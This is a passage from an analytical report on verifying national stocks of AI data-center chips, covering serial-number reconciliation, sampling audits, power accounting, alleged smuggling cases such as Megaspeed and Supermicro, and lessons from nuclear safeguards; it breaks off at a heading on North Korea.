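Within the same 120 days, the country would submit a register giving the location, type and quantity of its chips, how they are networked, and their serial numbers "where available". It would update the register at least every 90 days. "Where available" is a weakness, since nobody can match a chip to the register without a serial number. Large data-center chips generally have one, so a handover agreement could require serial numbers for every chip.

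The country should submit its list before it sees the manufacturers' lists. Otherwise it could copy the serial numbers of the missing chips into its declaration and invent a plausible fate for each. The receiving party needs delivery records from sources outside the country. The US Commerce Department has some in its export files, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today.

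Suppose the country lists 992,000 serial numbers and a computer finds 989,000 of them in the delivery records. Then 3,000 listed chips were apparently never delivered, and 11,000 delivered chips are missing from the list. The totals still differ by 8,000, but investigators have 14,000 mismatches to look into.

Many of the missing and unfamiliar numbers will cancel out. Perhaps 1,200 of the 3,000 unfamiliar numbers are typing errors that differ by one digit from a missing number. Repair records show that the other 1,800 belong to warranty replacements, and that the country sent back one of the missing chips for each. These corrections remove 3,000 entries from each list and leave 8,000 chips missing.

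If 600 of the unfamiliar chips had come from smugglers instead, the subtraction would still give 8,000, but 8,600 delivered chips would be missing. Investigators should therefore cancel one entry against another only when a document connects them.

### Auditing in two directions

Inspectors then go to the sites. They can start by using their own software to collect the serial numbers from every running server, but they also need to examine some of the hardware by hand.

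In an audit from records to floor, an inspector picks a serial number from the records and asks to see the chip, which helps find missing chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which describes how inspectors could use arms control methods to check chip accounts, calls these checks "diversion detection inspections". An operator could always claim that a missing chip had just been sent elsewhere, so the paper suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

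In an audit from floor to records, the inspector picks a rack, reads the serial numbers of its chips and looks them up in the records. This finds chips that nobody recorded. It would be especially useful in China, where Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of all compute. The manufacturer's records might show that a smuggled chip went to a distributor in another country. An operator could also hide unlisted chips in a storeroom or move them between rooms ahead of the inspectors, so other inspectors at the exits should check whatever leaves a room before its inspection.

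An audit from records to floor depends heavily on whose records the inspector uses. The country's own list of 992,000 chips omits the 8,000 missing ones, so she can't find them by sampling from it. If she samples from the manufacturers' 1,000,000 records, each draw has a 0.8% chance of picking a missing chip, and 373 draws give her a 95% chance of picking at least one. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might see only samples of the sales data. Even if the manufacturers refused to release their full lists, a few hundred entries drawn at random would probably reveal a gap of this size.

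Neither audit detects a chip that is both missing from the records and held at an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors who can't find hidden sites monitor only the compute that actors choose to show.

Inspectors who suspect a particular building could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, close to the 18 yearly visits under New START, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats as a precedent for inspecting data centers. The host has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search vehicles that leave during that time. But the draft requires its Executive Council to decide by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself.

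### How many chips to check

Nobody can take 940,000 chips out of their servers. If a share $q$ of the entries on a list is false, and inspectors check $n$ entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For the chips on the floor, a false entry might be an empty slot or a dummy board.

| False entries among 940,000 | Share | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
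|---|---|---|
| 94,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 9,400 | 1% | 299 |
| 940 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 16 | 0.0017% | about 176,000 |

The formula assumes inspectors might draw the same chip twice. This makes little difference except in the last row, where the true figure is about 160,000. Fleet size matters only because it affects the share that is false, so 299 checks would work about as well for ten million chips if 1% were false.

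If inspectors make 299 checks and find nothing wrong, as many as 9,400 entries could plausibly still be false, which is more than the 8,000 chips they already know are missing. They would need about 3,000 checks to bring the possible number of false entries below 1,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes, for a rough estimate, that examining one chip puts a hundred out of use for a day. On that assumption, 3,000 checks would take up less than 0.1% of the fleet's yearly capacity, while looking for as few as 16 false entries would take up about 5%.

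The formula also requires a random draw from the entire list. If all the dummies were at one of the country's 40 sites and inspectors visited five sites at random, they would have only a one in eight chance of visiting the right one. If they missed it, they would find no dummies, however many chips they checked. Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to draw from every site without visiting them all. The authorities name a serial number, and the holder has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby office, such as an embassy. They proposed this for exported chips, but a receiving party could set up its own depots.

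Inspectors also have to check that the hardware is genuine. A 2026 US indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald alleges that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers on them. Switching the machines on should expose such replicas, and a cryptographic challenge can then confirm a chip's identity.

### Hidden rooms at declared sites

Baker and colleagues distinguish between a secret cluster in its own building and one inside a data center that inspectors already know about. The second has some advantages for a cheater, because the site already has a large power supply and server deliveries there surprise nobody.

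Nuclear inspectors deal with this through design information verification, in which the operator submits the plans of a plant and inspectors check that the building matches them. At a data center, they would measure the halls and compare the total with the outside dimensions, open the rooms marked as offices or storage, and trace the main cables and cooling pipes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also suggests cameras in rooms that should contain no chips, and sensors or satellite images to detect any new rooms built later.

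A second check, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, compares the declared chips with the site's power use. They put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site that declares 50,000 H100s should use about 65 megawatts when they are all busy. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth, the meter should read 78 megawatts. If it reads 90, the extra 12 megawatts would be enough to run about 7,700 more H100s, including their cooling and other equipment.

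Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so inspectors can also calculate the site's power use from the flow and temperature of its cooling water. This would reveal a generator that bypasses the meter. If a site has transformers and chillers for 150 megawatts but declares only 78 megawatts of load, it has either room to grow or a hall that inspectors haven't seen. Comparing power with declared chips can also show that a declaration is too high, since a hall with a 10-megawatt supply could not run the 20,000 H100s its owner claims.

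Power accounting is fairly coarse. If the expected figure of 78 megawatts could be off by 5%, about 2,500 H100s could run unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart say the method becomes difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors, because many combinations of hardware could then produce the same load. It also can't detect chips in crates. Inspectors can use it to rule out a large hidden hall, but they have to search the building to rule out a few hidden racks.

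### Explaining the mismatches

The 12,000 chips under repair or in transit are the easiest to check, because most of them can be accounted for by waiting. A pallet that was on the road on 1 March should reach a data center within weeks, where inspectors can read the chips' serial numbers. The repair firm has its own log of what it received. Each entry needs a deadline so that missing chips can't stay listed as "in transit" indefinitely.

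Investigators can ask the foreign buyers of the 10,000 re-exported chips to confirm the serial numbers and then to send in a few of the chips. Investigators subtract confirmed exports from this country's balance, and those chips should then appear in the buyer's balance.

The 30,000 chips reported as scrapped are the hardest to reconcile. If 10% of the scrapping claims are false, 50 random checks have a 99.5% chance ($1-0.9^{50}$) of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, 50 checks have a 39% chance, and inspectors need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

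Catching a false claim is easier than finding out how many there are. If four of the first 50 claims are false, the best estimate for the whole list is 8%, or 2,400 chips, but the true number could plausibly be from about 700 to 5,800. After a result like that, the country should have to document every scrapped chip.

These probabilities assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only with probability $d$, the formula becomes

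$$P = 1-(1-qd)^n$$

If 1% of claims are false and a check has a 50% chance ($d$) of exposing a false claim, inspectors need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors only read a certificate that the country can print itself, $d$ is close to zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

A valid check therefore needs a document that links the board's serial number to the board's destruction on a known date. The evidence should also come from someone the country doesn't control, such as an independent recycler who recorded each board, or the supplier's engineers who found the fault. The broken board itself is better evidence, but its label could have come from another board, so inspectors should check that the processor is still attached and that the damage fits the supplier's report.

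Failure rates offer a rough test of the whole list. At 0.45% a year, a fleet of a million chips would lose 4,500 a year, so 30,000 failures would take almost seven years. That rate comes from a single site that replaced about five chips a year, and chips in other fleets may fail much more often. Still, a list of 30,000 should be mostly old models that the country retired. If it is full of recent chips, the country would need to explain why.

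The draft by Scher and colleagues largely avoids the problem for future losses. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body has certified their destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip without oversight. Governments could also buy up broken chips so that nobody repairs them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that owners might instead have to store old chips until they are obsolete. None of these measures helps with chips shredded before the agreement. If the receiving party also demanded an official witness for those, all 30,000 claims would fail and the gap would grow to 38,000.

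### The ledger of open items

Suppose that the country's explanations survive these checks. The balance then looks like this:

| Status at the cut-off date | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 940,000 | Electronic reading of every chip, physical checks of a sample |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | Destruction records by serial number, checked by sample |
| Under repair or in transit | 12,000 | Repair logs, later arrival |
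| Re-exported | 10,000 | Confirmation from buyers, checked by sample |
| Open | 8,000 | None |
| Delivered | 1,000,000 | Manufacturers' records |

Chips that are still unaccounted for need their own ledger, with a line for each chip giving its serial number, model, first buyer, last confirmed place and date, and the name of whoever is looking for it. The ledger should also give the total in H100 equivalents (H100e). For 8,000 missing chips, that would be 8,000 H100e if they are H100s but about 20,000 if they are GB200s.

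The country may find an explanation months later, such as a forgotten pallet in a warehouse. The receiving party should accept it on the same evidence it would have required at the start, and both sides should sign off the change. They should never close a line because it is old or the total seems small enough. Whether the 8,000 point to theft or poor bookkeeping is a separate question, which the ledger should leave open.

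Baker and colleagues point out that several small violations can add up to a large one, so each part of a check needs a stricter limit than the whole. The receiving party might tolerate 300 false scrap claims, 900 dummy boards and a few hundred late pallets. Each looks minor beside the 8,000, but together they would come to well over a thousand chips.

### Protecting commercial secrets

Baker and colleagues note that declarations of chip ownership reveal little that competitors could use directly, whereas declarations of what the chips compute would cover a lab's models and algorithms. An enemy might use a list of data centers to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

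The receiving party can also ask for less information. The register in the draft would include how the chips are networked, but companies guard that closely, and counting the chips doesn't require it. During a visit, the operator could cover network equipment and screens, as long as inspectors could still read the serial numbers of the chips in their sample.

The country could hand over its list as a set of encrypted files, one for each site, and release the key to a file when inspectors choose that site. The country couldn't alter the entries afterwards, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the sites they didn't visit. But they also couldn't match the entire list with the manufacturers' records. To do that, the two sides could use a computer that they have secured together, which would compare both lists and reveal only the mismatched numbers. Baker and colleagues propose this kind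 of equipment mainly for checking how companies use their chips.

The choice of inspectors also matters. A company may trust an international agency more than a rival government, but an agency has no intelligence service of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise, a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits inspectors to reporting what bears on the agreement, but it requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. China could therefore see an American company's register, and companies would probably fight that provision hardest.

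### When the chips sit in several landlords' halls

The procedure changes for a lab that rents most of its compute. For example, a lab might use 100,000 chips: 50,000 from one cloud company's fleet of 400,000, 30,000 from another cloud company, and 20,000 leased chips in a building that a separate operator runs for the lab. The manufacturers' records show deliveries to the chips' owners and may not name the lab, so there is no total of deliveries to the lab to start from.

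The receiving party has to start from the lab's contracts and invoices instead. Baker and colleagues propose that both owners and users of large clusters make declarations, which can then be compared. If the first cloud company lists 50,000 chips for the lab, those chips can supply 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its invoices charge the lab for 43.2 million, the lab was using 60,000 chips and the list is 10,000 short. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as only moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls.

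All the companies hosting the lab's chips need to use the same cut-off date, and the freeze has to cover which chips are assigned to each customer as well as where the chips are. A cloud company can switch a customer to different chips within seconds without anyone touching a rack. Unless it freezes the assignments, chips recorded as the lab's may be assigned to another customer by the next day.

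Records-to-floor checks still work, since the landlord can produce a listed chip, but it could produce one that serves another customer. To prevent this, inspectors need the assignments for every chip in the hall, with code names for the other tenants, to see whether two customers have claimed the same chip. Floor-to-records checks also need the full list, because most chips in a shared hall will be legitimately absent from the lab's declaration. Power accounting fails if one meter serves several tenants, though the building with the 20,000 leased chips can be checked like any other declared site.

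If chips are missing, the receiving party also has to work out who is responsible. Chips missing from the cloud company's fleet of 400,000 may have nothing to do with the lab. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that a provider that stays silent also comes under suspicion. The contracts would need to include this duty before the handover, along with a right for inspectors to enter the halls, which the lab can't grant because it doesn't own them.

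## What happened when real chip records were checked?

No state has handed over its chips yet, but American export controls have led people to compare chip records with actual chips. Whether a sale is legal often depends on where the chips end up, so officials, reporters and manufacturers have tried to find chips listed in shipping or sales records. They were looking for smuggling, which is a narrower task than counting every chip, and courts have tested only a few of the allegations.

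### Megaspeed: 136,000 imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, often to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It started in 2023 and within three years was the region's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware. In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's chip imports with what Nvidia staff had found when they visited its sites. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Nvidia's staff had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

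That leaves a gap of 50,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of them are B200s, a Blackwell model, so the gap equals about 111,000 H100e, or more than a fifth of what OpenAI's Abilene site held in March 2026. But the customs figure counts only chips received, and the published figures leave out any that Megaspeed had resold, returned or legally sent on to another country.

The dates may not match either. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian records of at least 17,544 GB300s, another Blackwell model, arriving in November 2025. Nvidia described the results of its visits in mid-November. If the 136,000 includes this batch and all of it arrived after the visits, the comparable gap is about 32,500.

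The mix of models is harder to explain. Cryptopolitan reports that more than half of the imported hardware was from the Blackwell line, but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, at least 68,000 were Blackwells. If Nvidia's staff saw 5,000 of those, at least 63,000 were missing, and the other 81,000 of the 86,000 chips they catalogued were older models. That is at least 13,000 more older chips than the customs records show arriving. Perhaps "more than half" refers to value, or the customs data missed some older shipments. A list of chips by model would probably have settled the question, but neither side has published one.

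Bloomberg later found a second shortfall of 50,000 chips, this time in the count Nvidia had given US officials of Megaspeed's purchases through Nvidia's hardware partners. If these are the same 50,000 chips, Nvidia may have checked Megaspeed's sites against a list that already left them out. Its inspectors could then have found every chip on the list and still missed more than a third of the imports.

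### Site visits by the manufacturer

Nvidia has described its findings in three ways. In mid-November 2025, it said the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were where they were supposed to be. A month later, after visits to more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive has since said the company "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses.

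The chips could well have been in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before a new American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start on 15 May 2025. The Trump administration scrapped the system, but a company that rushed to buy before the deadline might easily have more chips than places to install them. In eight-chip servers, 50,000 chips would fill about 6,250 crates, which would need a lot of warehouse space but no unusual amount of power.

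Other evidence makes Nvidia's account harder to accept. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of those operators told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

A manufacturer is in some ways well placed to inspect its chips, because it knows the hardware and has the serial numbers it issued. But Nvidia was checking a customer, and a finding of diversion would have cost it sales and raised questions about its controls. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in those controls. Nvidia also has no legal power to search a customer's buildings, so it depends on the customer to say where the chips are.

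Some visits only check that equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order that a broker calling himself William arranged for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection of this kind. Epoch AI includes 2,400 chips from this broker in its list of alleged smuggling. An installation check can confirm that hardware reached a building, but finding out whether it stayed there would take a later visit.

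### The Megaspeed investigations

American officials were investigating Megaspeed well before Bloomberg published its comparison. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, dated 17 November 2026, promises action over any criminal conduct that "may have occurred" but announces no charges against Megaspeed.

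The 17,544 GB300s reached Malaysia five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that Commerce has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. The chips may have come through another supplier. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that internal Megaspeed records seen by Reuters include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Malaysian customs valued the November imports at about $787 million, so the order and the imports may be the same hardware.

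The internal records list $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware deals, almost three times the value of the imports Bloomberg found. Some deals may have fallen through, and others may cover deliveries that came later or went to countries outside the customs data. An auditor would have to match each deal to a delivery before adding the hardware to the book inventory.

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced its own audit. Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, reports that the firm, which Megaspeed did not name, will inventory all the company's GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls. Megaspeed appears to have published no result by early December. An inventory could settle much of the dispute if the firm read the serial numbers and let someone compare them with the manufacturers' lists. But Megaspeed is paying for the work and may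 be able to keep the findings confidential.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 31 October that its investigation into Megaspeed was continuing. The ministry has also said that a police inquiry into Alice Huang, a former director, found insufficient evidence of offences relating to the company. Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that it had seen no clear evidence of violations. Both countries have since stepped up their inquiries, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

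On 23 November, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the companies now need a licence for any item subject to US export rules, and that officials will normally refuse one. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not state that any diversion took place.

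About two years after Commerce began its investigation, the US government had enough evidence to blacklist Megaspeed but had not publicly said where the 50,000 chips were. The customs records show chips entering Malaysia and Indonesia, but they would not show any later undeclared move.

Nvidia has begun checking its other sales. In late November, it told its server suppliers to stop all shipments while it rechecked their compliance with export rules, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*.

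### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

A much smaller case came closer to tracing the hardware. In November 2026, serial numbers in Chinese loan documents pointed to a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, in Shanghai. If a GB300 is roughly equivalent to a GB200, the rack is equivalent to 180 H100s, more than eleven times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites.

Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, identified it. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had shipped it to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample. Gigabyte's sales record shows the rack going to Malaysia, and the loan documents show it in China. The connection between the two records took about a year to come to light, and how the rack got from Malaysia to China remains unconfirmed.

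The loan documents were useful because a lender needs to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. If the documents listed only "one AI server rack", the borrower could hand over a cheaper rack or pledge the same one to two banks. A serial number prevents both, at least if the lenders compare their records. The borrower also has a reason to give the right number, because the loan depends on it and a false one could be fraud.

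A smuggler filling in an export form, by contrast, wants to disclose as little as possible about the real destination. The lender also kept its file for reasons unrelated to export controls, and neither Gigabyte nor its Malaysian customer helped write it. The file therefore worked like an entry in an independent chip registry, even though nobody had set one up. Leasing companies and insurers may keep similar lists.

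Such records cover only hardware that someone has borrowed against, so they omit hardware bought with cash. Dishonest borrowers also sometimes pledge goods they don't have. A made-up serial number probably wouldn't match a real Gigabyte rack, but a borrower could copy a genuine one from a photograph or an old invoice. The lender's file is therefore good evidence that the borrower claimed to have the rack, but weaker evidence that the rack was there, unless the lender visited it.

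Other Chinese financial records have revealed restricted hardware. Bloomberg found tax invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, had sold about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, 276 of them were Supermicro machines, but it is unclear which chips they contained or where Sharetronic got them.

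Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings that trace the supply chain one step further back. They indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Even if the filings are accurate, they don't show how the subsidiary obtained the servers.

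### Supermicro and the pass-through company

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of leading a scheme to send $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

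Prosecutors call the front "Company-1" in the indictment. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, they say that Company-1 could not store or use the quantities it was buying, and that brokers diverted most of the servers to China. They also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. Prosecutors give a specific amount for only part of the hardware, $510 million of servers that they say reached China in April and May 2025, or about a fifth of the total. Epoch AI had to use a range for the rest, and assumed in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

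Supermicro's sales records would show that Company-1 bought the servers. An investigator had to compare those purchases with the buyer's available space and power to see that something was wrong. Grunewald cites reporting that identifies Company-1 as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A supplier could have made this comparison before shipping the servers by asking the customer for the address and power contract of the site where it planned to install them.

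BIS, the US export-control bureau, put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI. The indictment came about ten months after the April and May shipments. The court hasn't yet decided whether the diversion took place as prosecutors describe it.

In a smaller case, the defendants have admitted smuggling. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale and that the customer had falsified his identity and paperwork. An auditor who relied on Lenovo's sales records would therefore have expected to find the chips in the United States.

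The size of the order was also a poor guide to how many chips left the country. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China, about a quarter of the 7,000 in the original order. Orders can fall through, and law enforcement seized $50 million of hardware and cash in the case. A receiving party that entered all 7,000 directly in its book inventory might spend months looking for chips that Hsu never received.

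### The Singapore servers

Singapore has dealt with several cases. In March 2025 its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, discussed a suspected fraud involving servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States to help find their final destination. Shanmugam said he did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Singapore could trace them that far, but it needed records or inspections from another government to trace them further.

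More recently, Tom's Hardware reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each held eight GPUs, that would be about 7,300 chips, but a server count alone doesn't establish the number or model of the chips. In another Singapore case, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI puts the alleged total at about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million.

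### Records at both ends

These cases differ in size and legal status, but in most of them the public evidence is much better for one end of the chips' route than for the other.

| Case | Evidence of where the chips started | Evidence of where they ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Customs records of 136,000 imports | Nvidia's catalogue of about 86,000; no published count for the rest |
| Gigabyte | Maker's record of one rack sent to Malaysia | Loan documents for the same rack in Shanghai |
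| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1 | Prosecutors' claim that $510 million of them reached China |
| Hao Global | Order for more than 7,000 chips | Plea agreement covering 1,776 |
| Sharetronic | Unknown | Tax invoices for about 300 servers in China |

This is partly because most of Nvidia's data center GPUs pass through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Officials depend largely on what these buyers and resellers tell them, and a smuggler has no reason to report the final transfer truthfully.

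Trade records sometimes show restricted chips reaching China. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together, the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's recorded imports. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. It counted only chips named in the documents, so its totals are almost certainly too low.

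Of the cases in the table, only the Gigabyte rack, which has 72 chips, has a serial number that publicly links a sale abroad to hardware in China. If investigators obtained the serial numbers of the 276 servers in Sharetronic's invoices, Supermicro could presumably make the same link by looking up each server's first buyer in its records.

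## What does an unexplained discrepancy prove?

Investigators may still be unable to locate some recorded chips after applying every documented explanation, like the 8,000 open items in the worked reconciliation or Megaspeed's 50,000. Such a gap proves only that the records don't match what investigators found. Someone may have hidden the chips, the owner may have thrown them away without paperwork, or some may have existed only in a database.

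### Innocent causes

| Cause | How it leaves a gap | What investigators would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or discarded chips | The owner scraps them and records nothing | Mostly old models, from many sites |
| Repair swaps | The replacement joins the books but the returned chip never leaves them | One missing and one unlisted number in the same server |
| Double entries | A supplier logs a re-sent pallet as a second delivery | Two similar deliveries, one without serial numbers |
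| Stock in transit | Nobody confirms a delivery that crossed the cut-off date | Entries that clear up within weeks |
| Poor old records | A company closes or changes its database and loses files | Missing chips from before a particular date |

The pattern among missing chips can be a useful clue. If 8,000 recent GB200s were missing and all had passed through one distributor, careless disposal would be a poor explanation.

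The number of chips an owner could lose through unrecorded failures depends on the failure rate, and measured rates differ widely. The American supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year. Meta reported in 2024 that in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory. If each fault hit a different GPU, that would be about 9% of the fleet a year. Some of those GPUs may have needed only a restart, so Meta probably replaced fewer. A fleet of a million chips would take almost two years to produce 8,000 failures at 0.45% a year, but only about a month at 9%. The receiving party should look at the fleet's own repair logs before judging a gap.

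An innocent explanation can be right about most of a discrepancy and still hide a theft. The United States can't account for almost six tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme. Officials have blamed inaccurate measurements, material stuck in pipes and clerical errors, mostly from the early Cold War, when output took priority over accounting. But Sokolski, in *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing*, writes that at least 100 kg of the missing uranium was stolen from a contractor in the 1960s and helped to supply Israel's weapons programme. Charles Ferguson, in a chapter of the same book, calls the theft alleged. If it happened, the official explanation could be correct for 98% of the missing material, even though the stolen uranium was enough for several bombs.

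### A base rate from weapons sent to Ukraine

No one has published how often honest chip owners have unexplained discrepancies, but American weapons in Ukraine offer a rough comparison. The Pentagon requires a serial-number inventory of sensitive items, such as Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, within 90 days of their entering its database and once a year after that. The DoD Inspector General (2024), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that in June 2023 these inventories were overdue for 59% of the equipment by value ($1.005 billion of $1.699 billion).

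The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found a large improvement a year later. Only 12% of items were overdue by May 2024, although the stock had grown to $2.6 billion. Most of the improvement came from paperwork, because Ukraine had begun sending quarterly lists of serial numbers that included weapons it had fired or lost. The auditors thought that many of the uncounted items from 2022 had probably also been fired or lost, before Ukraine recorded missile use by serial number. Ukraine had also mistakenly listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, then found that it still had them.

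The worst records were for weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine. The database had no inventory information for 30% of these, largely because the Pentagon and the State Department had no agreement for notifying the responsible offices of such transfers. Records of resold chips would probably have similar gaps.

These figures show that a holder's records can look very bad for ordinary reasons, and that most of the problem can disappear within a year once someone starts sending proper lists. They don't give a theft rate. An overdue inventory is a much weaker sign of theft than a chip that investigators have searched for and failed to find, and Task & Purpose notes that the first audit didn't examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. The comparison with chips is also limited, because Ukraine was using up weapons in a war and data centers don't use up chips that way.

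### South Africa: fifteen years of records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and secretly dismantled them before accepting full IAEA inspections in September 1991. It declared hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium without mentioning the bombs. Inspectors compared the uranium-235 that had entered its two enrichment plants with that in the product and waste, to check whether the plants had produced more than South Africa declared. The IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992) found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but the figures didn't balance at either plant.

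Luckily for the inspectors, the operators had broken their own rules by keeping 15 years of operating records. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American national laboratory, one inspector remembers rebuilding the plant's history with hand calculators. The team also sent samples of the records to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which confirmed their dates. The inspector had never doubted the records, because after reading the logs for a while he recognised the quirks of the people who wrote them and didn't think anyone could fake those.

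Part of the gap arose because the operators hadn't properly measured their depleted uranium, which they thought was worth little. When the IAEA pressed them, they measured about 600 cylinders of supposed waste and found much more highly enriched uranium than the inspectors had estimated. By September 1993 the gap at the plant that had supplied the bombs had shrunk substantially, and the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

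That didn't convince everyone. An outside estimate published the next month still left a difference of about two bombs' worth. American officials had also disagreed in 1992, when the CIA questioned the declaration and State Department analysts saw no reason to think cheating was the more likely explanation. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards who wrote another chapter of the Sokolski volume, says dismantling the plants and measuring the waste took well over a decade. The IAEA didn't include South Africa among the states where it judged that all nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2011.

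South Africa had concealed a weapons programme, yet its uranium total seems to have been about right. Inspectors could establish this because they had the logs and South Africa let them go anywhere at any time. Chip inspectors could similarly use a cluster's job logs and repair tickets to find out when a missing chip last worked and in which server.

### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

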